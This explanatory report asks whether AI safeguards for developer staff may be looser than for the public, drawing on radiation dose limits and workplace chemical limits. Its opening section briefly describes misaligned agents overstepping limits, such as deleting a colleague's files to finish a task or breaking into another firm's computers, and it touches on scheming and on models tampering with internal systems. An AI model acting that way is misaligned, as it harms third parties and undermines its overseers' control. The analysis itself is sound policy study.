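# Should AI Safety Requirements Differ Between Internal Users and the Public?

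## Who counts as an internal user, and what would a different safety standard mean?

Safety rules for many hazards are less strict for workers than for the public. Writers on occupational risk call this a double standard, and radiation limits are its clearest numerical example. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent expert body, recommends that radiation workers receive no more than 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year, averaged over five years, with no single year above 50 mSv. Its recommended limit for members of the public is 1 mSv a year. *Dose limits*, a page in the commission's online reference work, ICRPaedia, lists both figures. They exclude natural background radiation and the doses patients receive in medical care.

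AI companies also treat their own staff differently from everyone else. Staff often use a new model weeks or months before customers can, with fewer safeguards, and some models are never released outside the company. In August 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that its staff heavily used "Model 2", which it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

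The reasons behind the radiation limits might also support looser AI rules for staff, but that depends partly on what "staff" and "looser" mean, and both words can mean several things.

### Dose, risk and ALARA

The millisievert (mSv) measures radiation by its expected harm to health. The calculation starts with the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue, adjusts it for the type of radiation, and weights each organ by its contribution to the overall risk of cancer and heritable disease. A dose limit is the most radiation a person may lawfully receive from regulated sources in a given period. National limits sometimes differ from the ICRP's. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) declined in 1991 to adopt the 20 mSv figure and still allows workers 50 mSv a year.

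The linear no-threshold model (LNT) is the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level. If it holds, a year at 20 mSv adds twenty times as much risk as a year at 1 mSv. The NRC adopted LNT as a matter of policy and acknowledged at the time that nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer.

ALARA is the rule that operators keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that an operator that already meets the dose limits must still try to lower doses further. In the United States, the NRC (2026) proposed in July 2026 to replace the rule while keeping the worker and public limits, and the Energy Department has already stopped using it (Fortune, 2026).

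### Inside and outside the company

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, use nearly the same definition but exclude tools still under construction, requiring that the system be functioning and doing useful work inside the company. A half-trained model that engineers only measure would therefore not count until they let it write the company's code.

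Some models are deployed internally before public release, while others may never be released. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites GPT-4, which OpenAI used internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Internal uses also vary, from help with a legal or personnel task to running large parts of a research programme with little supervision.

The outer boundary is less settled, and Pistillo collects several wordings. One, by the researchers Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney, covers models open to employees "and perhaps to a few external experts". Meta's covers models available only to "Meta personnel". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in a version the company has since replaced, equated internal users with "our employees" and external users with "our users and customers", and placed both under its standards for safe deployment. Neither phrase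 clearly covers someone an outside firm pays to rate the model's answers.

Four groups are therefore worth keeping apart.

- **Employees** work for the developer under its contracts and policies, and usually reach a model through the developer's own systems.
- **Contractors** do paid work for the developer without being on its staff, often through another firm. They can be numerous. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* put the number of people with access through Anthropic's human feedback platforms at roughly 50,000, and outside vendors had done the vetting.
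- **Trusted outside users** are vetted customers, partners or testers who get a model with fewer safeguards than the public version. OpenAI's "Trusted Access for Cyber" programme, through which it planned to give a small set of companies a model with strong hacking skills, is an example from Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).
- **The public** gets the released version, if there is one, with the standard safeguards.

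An internal user is any person or program that uses a model through the developer's own systems. This includes employees, contractors, and automated agents that employees start, which may call other models hundreds of times without the employee seeing each request. Trusted outside users are not internal users, even if their version of the model has minimal safeguards, because the developer does not run their workplace.

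### Safeguards, agents and misalignment

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm from a model. Some safeguards are part of the model, such as refusal training, which teaches it to turn down dangerous requests. Others are outside the model. A blocking filter checks requests and answers as they pass, access limits restrict who can use the model and what it can reach, isolation cuts it off from other computers, and monitoring lets people or other programs review what it has done.

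A helpful-only model is a version of a model that its developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Companies use these versions for research and testing, where Kwon and Casper say unrestricted models provide more value. The term describes only the model's training. Whether or not a model refuses harmful requests, a company can monitor it closely on an isolated machine or run it without monitoring.

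An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools, for example to run code. The same underlying model may have very different tools when staff use it than when the public does, and a list of filters would not show this difference. Kwon and Casper point out that a customer chatbot cannot change the company's production systems, whereas an internal research system might be able to read private code, write new code and start training another model.

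A model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers did not intend and would reject. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) defines misalignment more briefly as AI going against intended goals. Misalignment need not involve concealment. Stix and colleagues reserve "scheming" for systems that pursue misaligned goals covertly and strategically. An agent that deletes a colleague's files because they block its task is misaligned but not scheming.

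Background checks on everyone with access reduce the chance of misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. They do much less to prevent misalignment, such as a model pursuing a harmless goal by harmful means, because the person who set the goal may be trustworthy. In a risk report, Anthropic treats misalignment as a danger particularly within organisations, where a model with powerful access could act on its own to exploit or tamper with the organisation's systems.

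### The user and the person at risk

The person who uses a hazardous thing may not be the person who suffers if it goes wrong. In occupational health the worker is usually both, so the two roles are easy to confuse. A technician who handles a radioactive source, for example, also receives the dose.

The radiation limits nevertheless depend on who is exposed. ICRPaedia's *Quotes from Publications on the System of Radiological Protection* gives the ICRP's definition of occupational exposure as "all radiation exposure of workers incurred as a result of their work", which the commission then narrows to exposures that management can reasonably be held responsible for. Public exposure is everything else, apart from medical exposure. If a nuclear plant releases radioactive material into a river, the limit for people downstream is still 1 mSv, even though the limit for the trained workers who run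 the plant is 20 mSv.

The ICRP's radiation rules depend on the situation of the person at risk. The commission counts the exposure of a pregnant worker's embryo or fetus as public exposure, even though it happens in the workplace and in the worker's own body. Once the worker has declared the pregnancy, the extra dose to the fetus should stay at about 1 mSv for the remaining months. The commission also relaxes the limits for some people, including informed volunteers on urgent rescue missions and relatives who knowingly comfort a patient after treatment with radioactive material, even though these relatives are not at work and do not operate anything.

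AI companies use "internal" and "external" to describe who operates a model, regardless of who it might harm. If an employee sets an agent to work and it breaks into another firm's computers, the employee is the user, but the other firm and its customers bear the loss. This is an example of third-party risk, meaning risk to people who neither use the system nor agreed to its use. Ordinary customers can also cause such harm, and they can be harmed themselves, for example by following a chatbot's bad medical advice.

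"The public" therefore has two meanings in discussions of AI: the people who use the released model, and everyone whom a model might harm, including those who have never used one. The first meaning applies to a rule that gives staff more access than the public, and the second applies to the 1 mSv limit. The exact equivalent of the 20 mSv limit would be a rule about how much danger AI company staff may themselves face, which is narrower than a rule about how dangerous a model they may operate.

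### Three meanings of "different requirements"

Setting different requirements for staff and the public may mean accepting different levels of risk, so that one group is allowed to bear, or impose, a greater chance of harm even after all precautions are taken. On the linear no-threshold model, the radiation limits differ in this way, because a worker at the limit carries twenty times the added risk of a member of the public at theirs. People who doubt the model also question this interpretation. In October 2022, Daniel Sowers wrote in an answer for the Health Physics Society, a body of radiation-safety specialists, that at such low doses the higher limit "does not directly correspond to a higher risk". If doses up to 20 mSv did no harm, the two limits would protect workers and the public equally.

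The proposal may instead be to use different measures that reach the same level of risk. Suppose that one in every thousand requests from the public seeks something dangerous, and that a filter stops 99% of those. Ten dangerous requests in every million get through. If carefully vetted staff have no filter but make such a request only once in 100,000 times, their rate of misuse is also ten in a million. Anthropic (2026) still publishes a non-binding plan from October 2024 that follows this logic. Under the plan, if a partner's work required adjusting the usual safeguards, vetting the partner would serve as a "compensating control".

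The arithmetic covers only misuse by people. If the main worry is a misaligned agent, vetting staff does not make up for a missing filter, and the company would need another measure, such as isolation or monitoring, before it could call the two levels equal.

Training and monitoring can also accompany a higher level of risk without cancelling it. A 2005 ICRP consultation draft, since superseded by the commission's 2007 recommendations, tied its 20 mSv level to situations in which exposed people benefit in some way and receive information and training, along with monitoring or assessment. A badge records a worker's dose but does not reduce it from 20 mSv to 1 mSv. Extra measures for staff therefore do not show which kind of difference is at work. Determining that requires comparing the risk that remains with those measures in place.

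Radiation doses can be compared in millisieverts, but AI risk has no equivalent unit, and developers mostly rate it in words. In the August 2026 report that mentioned Model 2, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported. Anthropic also said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. Without a common unit, it is hard to check a claim that staff and customers are equally protected by different means.

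Finally, the difference may be in timing. Staff or trusted testers get a model first, and the public gets it after further tests or once more safeguards are ready. OpenAI planned something similar for its Astra model in September 2026, with a broad release soon but the most powerful cybersecurity abilities limited at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Unlike permanent internal use, this arrangement ends with the wider release. Until then, the early users have a model that the developer does not yet consider ready for everyone, and someone bears more risk for those weeks or months unless other measures make up for the missing safeguards.

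## Why may radiation workers receive higher doses than the public?

US law allows radiation workers up to 50 mSv a year and members of the public 1 mSv, a ratio of 50 to 1. The ICRP's recommended limits differ by a factor of 20. The ICRP chose its two limits by partly different methods and did not set the ratio between them directly. Neither ratio was calculated from how much extra risk a worker's consent or training can justify.

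### How the ICRP chose its limits

The ICRP first published its present public limit in 1985, according to the NRC, and added the 20 mSv figure for workers in Publication 60, its 1990 recommendations. Publication 60 explains both limits, and the ICRP kept them in Publication 103 in 2007. According to Cool (2012), in *On what basis are the occupational dose limits set to be higher*, the commission wanted to set limits so that anyone who continually received slightly more would run an added risk that people could reasonably call "unacceptable" in normal circumstances. Such a limit marks the edge of what is tolerable rather than a boundary between safe and harmful doses, and Cool acknowledges that choosing it involves "social judgments".

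For workers, the commission considered the dose a person accumulates over a whole career. It set the highest acceptable dose at 1 sievert (1,000 mSv), which corresponds to an added risk of about 5%. Spread evenly over 50 working years, that dose is 20 mSv a year.

For the public, the commission again began by asking what dose would have consequences that society could reasonably call unacceptable. The calculations suggested a limit not much above 1 mSv a year, but they also showed that even 5 mSv a year, continued indefinitely, would barely change the death rate at any given age. Because these results gave no clear answer, the commission also looked at natural background radiation, which may do some harm but accounts for only a small part of the ill health in society. Natural sources other than radon, a radioactive gas whose levels vary greatly from place to place, give a person about 1 mSv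 a year, and at least twice that at high altitudes and in some geological areas. The 1 mSv limit for the public therefore allows an added dose about equal to the extra radiation a person receives from living in the mountains.

### Lifetime risk at the limits

The ICRP's yearly dose limit is 20 times higher for workers than for the public, but the lifetime risk from exposure at the limit is only about 10 times higher. One reason is that a career lasts about 50 years, whereas a member of the public can be exposed from birth, so the public's lifetime risk is usually calculated over 70 years. The other is that a given dose does more harm, on average, to a population that includes children. ICRP Publication 103 puts the risk at 4.2% per sievert for adult workers and 5.7% per sievert for the whole population. Both figures cover cancer, weighted by how deadly and disabling each type is, plus a small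 amount for heritable disease.

| Limit | Years at the limit | Total dose | Risk per sievert | Added lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRP, workers: 20 mSv a year | 50 | 1,000 mSv | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| NRC, workers: 50 mSv a year | 50 | 2,500 mSv | 4.2% | 10.5% |
| ICRP and NRC, public: 1 mSv a year | 70 | 70 mSv | 5.7% | 0.4% |

The ratio for the ICRP limits is 20 × (50/70) × (4.2/5.7), or about 10.5. For the NRC limits it is about 26, roughly half the ratio of the yearly figures. All these numbers assume the linear no-threshold model and a lifetime exactly at the limit, which hardly anyone experiences. The NRC gives a slightly lower figure for the public, 0.35%, because it uses a round coefficient of 5% per sievert. It compares this with the average American's 20% lifetime risk of dying from cancer.

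The NRC's 50 mSv limit has a different origin. When the agency last rewrote its radiation rules, in 1991, it largely followed the ICRP's 1977 recommendations. It aimed to make a worker's risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer roughly equal to the risk of death in industries without radiation. The two risks are comparable only if typical doses stay far below the limit. A career spent at the limit carries a 10.5% risk over 50 years, or about two deaths per thousand workers for each year worked, which is many times the rate of fatal accidents in most industries.

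The NRC cited its regulatory experience when it declined to follow the ICRP in lowering the worker limit from 50 to 20 mSv. In 2012 its commissioners rejected a staff recommendation to start preparing the case for a lower limit. In 2015 petitioners asked the NRC to double the worker limit to 100 mSv and raise the public limit to the same figure, partly on the theory that low doses are good for people. The NRC refused in 2021 because it found no compelling evidence for the theory and no authoritative scientific body that supported using it in regulation.

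### The official reasons for the gap

Shorter exposure and the absence of children explain only part of the difference. If they explained all of it, the two limits would carry the same lifetime risk, and the worker limit would be about 2 mSv a year. The remaining factor of ten needs another justification. Official documents give several, often where a regulator is explaining an exception.

Choice is the most familiar justification, but the clearest statements about it concern people who are not workers. ICRP Publication 103, as reproduced in ICRPaedia, describes relatives who help care for patients as receiving their doses "knowingly and willingly". The NRC likewise writes that such caregivers "knowingly consent to being exposed above the public dose limit". When the NRC discusses planned doses above the yearly limit for workers, it emphasises information instead. The employer authorises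 the dose and must tell the worker its purpose, expected size and risks. How freely workers can refuse is a central question in ethical criticism of their higher limits.

The ICRP's principle of justification requires any new source of radiation to bring "sufficient individual or societal benefit to offset the detriment it causes". Because the benefit can go to society at large, the principle applies equally to a plant's workers and its neighbours and cannot explain why their limits differ. The ICRP's 2005 consultation draft came closer to explaining this by linking the 20 mSv level to some benefit for the exposed people themselves.

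The argument from age is easier to quantify, because the higher risk coefficient for the whole population partly reflects children's greater sensitivity. The NRC uses this argument when it proposes to relax the public limit for visitors on a plant's own land, reasoning that "the majority of these individuals will be adults". The agency also excludes groups that regulators treat as more vulnerable from planned doses above the yearly limit, writing that "declared pregnant women and minors would not be allowed to participate". This selection does not involve testing the remaining workers for individual sensitivity to radiation.

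A plant can control its workers' doses better than the public's because it can supervise and monitor its workers. The NRC would require a more detailed analysis before raising the public limit outside a plant's boundary, partly because the operator has so little control there. Inside the plant, managers can shorten a task, add shielding or send a worker home. The agency also notes that "occupationally exposed individuals are usually monitored", whereas it generally relies on calculated doses for the public. An employer can use badge readings to stop a worker before they reach the limit. Without such readings for its neighbours, a plant has to make assumptions about how much they eat, drink and breathe, and leave a margin for error.

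Workplace limits for chemicals are also looser than public ones, and regulators defend them on some of the same grounds.

### Duties that come with the higher limit

US regulations (10 CFR Parts 19 and 20) set out what employers must do for radiation workers. Most of these duties begin at doses far below 50 mSv.

Under section 19.12, an employer must instruct anyone whose work is likely to give them a dose of more than 1 mSv in a year, which is also the limit for the public. The instruction must cover where radioactive material is present, what health risks it carries, how to reduce exposure and how to respond to an alarm. It must also cover the worker's duty to report unsafe conditions and right to request dose reports.

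Adults likely to exceed 5 mSv, a tenth of the yearly limit, must be individually monitored. They usually wear a dosimeter, a small device that records their accumulated external dose. An adult who expects to receive 3 mSv must therefore have training but need not wear a dosimeter. Nicole Martinez, a radiation-safety specialist at Clemson University and a member of the ICRP, would prefer a monitoring threshold of 1 mSv, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026).

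Employers must keep records of the doses they monitor, but in 2007 the NRC limited routine yearly reports to workers above a set dose and those who ask for one. It also stopped requiring employers to seek a worker's cumulative dose history, except before a "planned special exposure", a procedure for exceeding the yearly limit. Someone who moves between plants can therefore have a record of each year's dose without any employer having added them up. The ICRP derived its worker limit from a career total, but US law does not cap that total.

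Part 20 sets tighter limits for workers under 18 and for workers who declare a pregnancy. Workers under 18 may receive at most a tenth of the adult limits, or 5 mSv a year to the whole body. Once a worker declares a pregnancy in writing, which is voluntary, the employer must keep the dose to the fetus below 5 mSv over the whole pregnancy. If the fetus had already received 4.5 mSv or more before the declaration, the rule allows at most 0.5 mSv more. The ICRP's figure of about 1 mSv after the declaration is stricter. For both groups, US employers must begin individual monitoring at 1 mSv instead of the usual 5 mSv.

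### What workers actually receive

Most US radiation workers receive doses within the public limit of 1 mSv a year. In the background to its 2007 rule, the NRC reported that this was true of about 80% of the people whom employers monitored each year. The figure is old, but in 2026 the NRC still said workers rarely approach "even small fractions" of their limits. It attributed this to employers' efforts to manage doses, which generally follow ALARA.

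The large gap between the limits therefore matters mainly to a minority of workers, such as those who do maintenance in high-radiation areas. For most workers, the requirement to keep lowering doses has probably mattered more than the limit. For the same reason, studies of radiation workers mostly measure the effects of small doses.

The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) is one of the largest studies of radiation workers. Its 2023 analysis of about 310,000 workers in France, Britain and the United States found that the death rate from solid cancers rose by 52% per gray of accumulated dose. For the gamma rays and X-rays that account for most of these workers' exposure, a gray is about equal to a sievert, so 100 mSv would raise the rate by about 5%. For accumulated doses below 100 milligray, the estimated increase per gray roughly doubled, but the margin of error also widened. According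 to Nuclear News, published results from INWORKS and another large project, the Million Person Study, support a linear relationship between dose and risk for some cancers, even at low doses.

These findings weaken the claim that a higher worker limit involves no extra risk, but they do not settle what happens at very low doses, where smoking, diet and chance can easily hide a small effect. The ICRP acknowledged in Publication 103 that population studies alone generally cannot show whether a few tens of millisieverts cause cancer. But the NRC cites a 2020 review that concluded that any threshold for such effects would be no higher than about 10 mSv. The NRC's and ICRP's worker limits are both above that figure.

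### The public limit as a boundary on the plant

A technician's agreement to a higher dose does not allow a plant to expose members of the public to more than 1 mSv. The NRC currently applies this limit to the public even on the plant's own land, so it covers delivery drivers and visitors on tours.

Neighbours do not have to do anything to receive this protection, such as undergo training or wear dosimeters, and the plant cannot make up for a larger release by warning them. To show that it complies with the limit, a nuclear power plant calculates the dose to a hypothetical "maximally exposed individual", who represents the greatest exposure through food, time spent nearby and other uses of the surrounding area. Actual residents should receive lower doses than this person, so if this person's dose is within the limit, theirs should be too.

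Plants also work to stricter figures for particular releases. The NRC's current constraint for radioactive emissions to the air is 0.1 mSv a year, a tenth of the public limit. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once examined emissions from 412 facilities and found that most exposed nobody to more than 0.01 mSv a year and none exceeded 0.1 mSv. By that measure, neighbours' doses were much further below the public limit than most workers' doses were.

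Since 1991, a licensee (a plant, hospital or other organisation with an NRC licence) has been able to ask the NRC to approve a temporary public dose limit of up to 5 mSv. The NRC intended this exception for existing facilities that had trouble meeting the 1 mSv limit, which was new at the time. The licensee has to show why it needs the higher limit and how it will control the dose.

### Caregivers

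People who look after patients treated with radioactive material may sit beside a hospital bed or share a bed with a spouse who has just come home. These caregivers are members of the public, but the NRC allows them higher doses than other members of the public, and the ICRP generally exempts informed caregivers of released patients from the public limit.

US hospitals can already allow a visitor up to 5 mSv, and the NRC has granted exemptions that let caregivers receive 20 mSv. The NRC now proposes to make 20 mSv the standard limit for caregivers while the patient has to stay in hospital. After the patient goes home, a caregiver who has learned about the risks and consented could receive up to 50 mSv for each course of treatment, equal to a worker's yearly limit. The limit for other visitors and household members would stay at 5 mSv.

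The proposed rule defines a caregiver as an adult who supports or comforts the patient for "non-commercial gains". The NRC argues that this care is "beneficial, or possibly essential, to the wellbeing of the patient", that caregivers consent knowingly, and that the exposure is temporary. Caregivers are unpaid and usually have no professional training in radiation safety. Their higher limit therefore shows that regulators will sometimes accept informed consent and a close personal interest in place of full workplace protections. The higher limit applies only to the caregiver's dose, and the hospital must still protect other visitors and nearby patients.

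### The NRC's 2026 proposal

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the linear no-threshold model and ALARA. The agency responded with the July 2026 proposal, which keeps both yearly limits. It also keeps the linear model, because the NRC found no scientific consensus on a safe threshold and no alternative ready for use in regulation. But the agency says it would no longer strictly follow the model's assumption that even the smallest dose carries some risk.

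The NRC would remove ALARA from the regulations, except in one passage that must match an EPA standard. It complains that operators and inspectors have applied the principle "without a reasonable stopping point", so they came to expect any available reduction in dose, however small. A "graded approach" would replace ALARA, with set duties at set doses. Most of these duties already exist, including training at 1 mSv and monitoring at 5 mSv.

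Under NRC guidance, an employer could decline a further dose reduction that costs more than $5,200 for each person-rem avoided. One person-rem is 10 mSv to one person or 1 mSv to each of ten people. If the risk of cancer death is 5% per sievert, this comes to about $10 million for each expected death avoided.

The proposal also creates a "planned occupational dose limit extension", which would let an employer use the part of a worker's allowance left over from earlier years. The allowance is 250 mSv over five years, with a maximum of 100 mSv in any single year. If a worker received 10 mSv in each of the past four years, 210 mSv would remain, and the employer could authorise up to 100 mSv this year. A dose of 100 mSv would equal the ICRP's recommended limit for five years and be double its limit for a single year.

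The extension is meant to be easier to use than the planned special exposure, which also permits double the yearly limit. A planned special exposure requires the employer to reconstruct the worker's lifetime dose, and the worker's lifetime total from such exposures may not exceed five times the yearly limit. No licensee has reported using one since the NRC introduced them in 1991. For the extension, employers would need the worker's dose for only the current year and the previous four. They would have to approve the extra dose in writing beforehand and inform the worker of the risks.

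For people outside the plant, the NRC would raise the constraint on radioactive releases from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year. It estimates that 70 years at the higher level would cause 0.09 fatal cancers per 100 people, compared with 0.04 at the present level. A plant that exceeded 0.25 mSv could propose a higher constraint below 1 mSv if it could show that corrective measures were not worth their cost. Any licensee could also ask to exceed the 1 mSv limit, and the NRC would remove the present 5 mSv ceiling on such requests. For areas outside plant boundaries, it expects to approve these requests only if the higher doses would be brief or affect few people.

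### Criticism and current status

Martinez supports the graded approach in principle but objects to extending yearly limits without considering lifetime exposure. She also worries that employers might reward workers for taking higher doses, which would make it harder to regard their consent as informed and voluntary. Amir Bahadori, a radiation-safety specialist at Kansas State University, finds the proposal generally consistent with current science but told Nuclear News that it overlooks key studies supporting the linear model. The NRC expects the industry to save about $9.5 million a year. Bahadori calls that "quite small" and thinks higher pay demands could cancel it out if workers' doses, or their perception of the risk, increased.

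The Environmental Protection Network, which draws on more than 800 former EPA staff and appointees, is harsher in *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). It calls the changes "deeply flawed" and wants the NRC to redo them entirely or abandon them. Pappas points out that people living near nuclear facilities could receive more radiation than they do now.

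Doses could also rise towards the limits once ALARA is gone. The NRC replies that the limits are "well below levels associated with known health effects". This is hard to reconcile with the agency's decision to leave the worker limit at 50 mSv while accepting that harm is unlikely to have a threshold above 10 mSv. A better argument for the proposal is that existing plants could keep their present programmes, and many probably will. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports that NRC chairman Ho Nieh expects little change at existing large reactors. The effect may be greater at new, smaller reactors, whose designers would start without ALARA.

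The proposal does not yet appear to be final. The comment period closed on August 31, 2026, and the NRC had said in July that it expected to finish the rule in the coming months, but no news of a final rule had appeared by late November. On October 22 the NRC completed a different rule, on the use of government reactor test data, which *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes as the first major change to reactor regulations under Trump's order. Until a final radiation rule takes effect, organisations with NRC licences must still follow ALARA. The Energy Department's rules have not included ALARA since January 2026, and nothing has directly replaced it, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

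## Why are workplace chemical limits looser than public ones?

The NRC sets radiation limits for both the workers and the neighbours of the plants it licenses. For toxic chemicals, two US agencies split that job under different laws. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets limits for workplace air, while the EPA regulates pollution that reaches the public. Their figures for the same chemical can differ by a factor of 100 or more.

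Benzene is a useful example because both agencies have drawn on studies of the same factory workers to estimate its dangers. It is a liquid that evaporates easily, occurs in petrol and is used to make many other chemicals. Breathing it for years can cause leukaemia.

### The two sets of figures for benzene

OSHA limits workers' exposure to benzene vapour to 1 part per million parts of air (1 ppm), averaged over an eight-hour workday. OSHA's *Substance Safety Data Sheet, Benzene* also gives a short-term limit of 5 ppm over any 15 minutes. The eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, defines exposure as what would occur without a respirator, so a worker who wears one may inhale less than the measured amount. The standard exempts most handling of petrol after it leaves bulk terminals, so it does not cover petrol station staff.

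The EPA has no matching legal limit for benzene in outdoor air. Its benzene assessment instead estimates the added leukaemia risk for someone who breathes a given concentration day and night for a lifetime. The risk is 1 in 10,000 at 13 to 45 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³) and 1 in a million at 0.13 to 0.45 µg/m³. The EPA gives ranges because two research teams reached different estimates of how much benzene the factory workers had breathed.

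The EPA has used these two risk levels to guide its rules on hazardous air pollutants since 1989. It generally treats about 1 in 10,000 as the highest acceptable risk for a plant's most exposed neighbour, and it tries to keep as many people as possible below 1 in a million. OSHA's limit for benzene is 1 ppm, or about 3,200 µg/m³. That is 71 to 246 times the concentration that the EPA links to a 1-in-10,000 risk, and more than 7,000 times the concentration for 1 in a million.

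### How much of the gap is exposure time

The EPA's figures assume constant exposure, but workers breathe workplace air for only part of the day, the week and their lives. Suppose someone works eight hours a day, five days a week, for 45 years of a 70-year life. The average over the whole lifetime is then:

1 ppm × 8/24 × 5/7 × 45/70 ≈ 0.15 ppm

That is about 490 µg/m³. Multiplying it by the EPA's risk per microgram gives the worker's added risk.

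| Exposure to benzene | Lifetime average (µg/m³) | Added lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ppm, day and night for life | 3,200 | 7 to 25 in 1,000 |
| 1 ppm at work for 45 years | 490 | 1.1 to 3.8 in 1,000 |
| EPA's 1-in-10,000 level | 13 to 45 | 0.1 in 1,000 |
| EPA's 1-in-a-million level | 0.13 to 0.45 | 0.001 in 1,000 |

Exposure time therefore explains a factor of about 6.5. The rest is a real difference in accepted risk, since a career of exposure at OSHA's limit carries 11 to 38 times the 1-in-10,000 risk. After similar adjustments, the radiation limits still differ by a factor of about ten.

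Counting only hours slightly understates the remaining factor, because people breathe more heavily at work than at rest. When the EPA converts workplace exposures to estimate harms other than cancer, it assumes that a worker inhales 10 of the day's 20 cubic metres of air on the job. Using 10/20 instead of 8/24 raises the lifetime average to 0.23 ppm and the remaining factor to between 16 and 57.

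All of these risk estimates depend on an assumption much like the linear no-threshold model for radiation. The EPA's assessment cites 96 calculations that used different models and exposure estimates. The lowest put the risk from continuous exposure to 1 ppm at 8.6 in 100,000. If that were right, even a full career at OSHA's limit would carry a risk below 1 in 10,000. The EPA kept the linear assumption because nobody understood the biology well enough to choose another curve, and some data suggested that low exposures might do more harm per microgram than high ones.

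The EPA derived its cancer figures for benzene from workers at Ohio plants that made Pliofilm, a rubber film, and then applied those figures to everyone. The remaining gap therefore does not come from evidence that the public is more sensitive to benzene.

### The 1980 benzene decision

OSHA first regulated benzene in 1971, when it adopted a 10 ppm limit from a private standards body. In 1977 a government study of the Pliofilm plants reported at least five times the expected number of leukaemia cases among people who had worked there in the 1940s. In response, OSHA lowered the limit to 1 ppm in 1978. It presumed that any exposure to a carcinogen was unsafe unless clearly proven otherwise, so it aimed for the lowest level that industry could achieve.

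The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for four justices that a workplace can be "safe" without being free of risk. Before tightening a limit, OSHA must find that workers face a "significant" risk and that the change would reduce it. Stevens faulted the agency for relying on its general policy about carcinogens instead of making that finding. William Rehnquist, the fifth justice to vote against the limit, argued instead that Congress had given OSHA too little guidance on how strict to be.

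Stevens gave the example that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but if regularly inhaling petrol vapour had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, "a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant". Only three of the nine justices joined this part of the opinion, in which Stevens also warned that the test was not a "mathematical straitjacket". OSHA has nevertheless used a risk of 1 in 1,000 over a working lifetime as a benchmark ever since.

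The agencies' different risk benchmarks could alone make workplace limits ten times looser than public ones. OSHA can readily defend a new limit when workers face a risk above 1 in 1,000, but has a harder time below that level. The EPA starts to regard the public's risk as too high at about 1 in 10,000. Neither agency arrived at this difference by asking how much more risk workers should bear.

The risk in the benzene dispute was close to the benchmark. An industry witness calculated that current exposures would kill at most two workers in 30,000 every six years. That would be 15 deaths over 45 years in a workforce of constant size, or 1 in 2,000. OSHA rejected the estimate as too low but did not offer its own. On the EPA's later figures, a career at the old 10 ppm limit would have carried a risk of 1% to 4%.

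### Feasibility and the EPA's different laws

OSHA reissued the 1 ppm limit in 1987, this time with a finding of significant risk. By the EPA's figures, the risk at that limit is slightly above 1 in 1,000, so the Supreme Court's test would not necessarily prevent OSHA from setting a lower limit, but a lower limit would also have to be feasible.

Congress directed OSHA to choose the standard that best ensures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers material harm to health, even after regular exposure throughout a working life. Without that qualifier, this would be among the strictest duties in US safety law. In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled that OSHA does not have to show that the benefits of such a standard outweigh its costs, but it must show that the affected industries can meet the standard and survive.

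OSHA loosened its proposed ban on skin contact with liquid benzene after tyre manufacturers objected that workers could not wear gloves for some tasks and that nobody sold solvents completely free of benzene. It exempted liquids containing up to 0.5% benzene, and the cut-off was to fall to 0.1% after three years. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in the same decision, again because OSHA had not found a significant risk.

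Monitoring was another argument for accepting a looser limit. Stevens called it a "backstop". If OSHA set the limit at 5 ppm, it could still require air measurements and medical tests at lower exposures. The results would show whether the limit was too high, and employers could move unusually susceptible workers before they suffered permanent damage. A plant's neighbours have no comparable programme of blood tests.

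The EPA's laws deal with cost differently. Under the Clean Air Act, the agency first decides what level of risk is acceptable without considering cost, and weighs cost only when deciding how much further to reduce the risk. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which covers chemicals in commerce, requires the EPA to evaluate a chemical's risks "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors", as quoted by a federal appeals court in *Labor Council v. EPA* (2021). If the EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must regulate the chemical until the risk is no longer unreasonable, as the agency explained in a rule on the solvent methylene chloride (EPA, 2025).

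### Healthier workers and the EU's REACH rules

European rules build a difference between workers and the public into how exposure limits are calculated. REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, requires companies to work out a "derived no-effect level", the exposure that people should not exceed, for many hazardous substances. Companies usually start from the highest dose that caused no harm in an animal study, convert it to a human equivalent, and divide the result by several assessment factors that allow for uncertainty.

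One of these factors covers differences between people. The European Chemicals Agency's guidance sets its default at 5 for workers and 10 for the general population. If the starting point after every other adjustment were 50 milligrams per cubic metre of air, dividing by this factor would give a limit of 10 milligrams for workers and 5 for the public. Differences in exposure time widen this gap further.

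The smaller factor, 5, assumes that workers are healthier adults, because the workforce excludes children, very old people and people who are severely ill. Employed people are also healthier on average than the general population, partly because illness forces some people out of work, which epidemiologists call the healthy worker effect. But this assumption is about the group, and nobody tests each worker before applying it. The factor is also supposed to cover workers who are pregnant, have asthma or break down a particular chemical unusually slowly.

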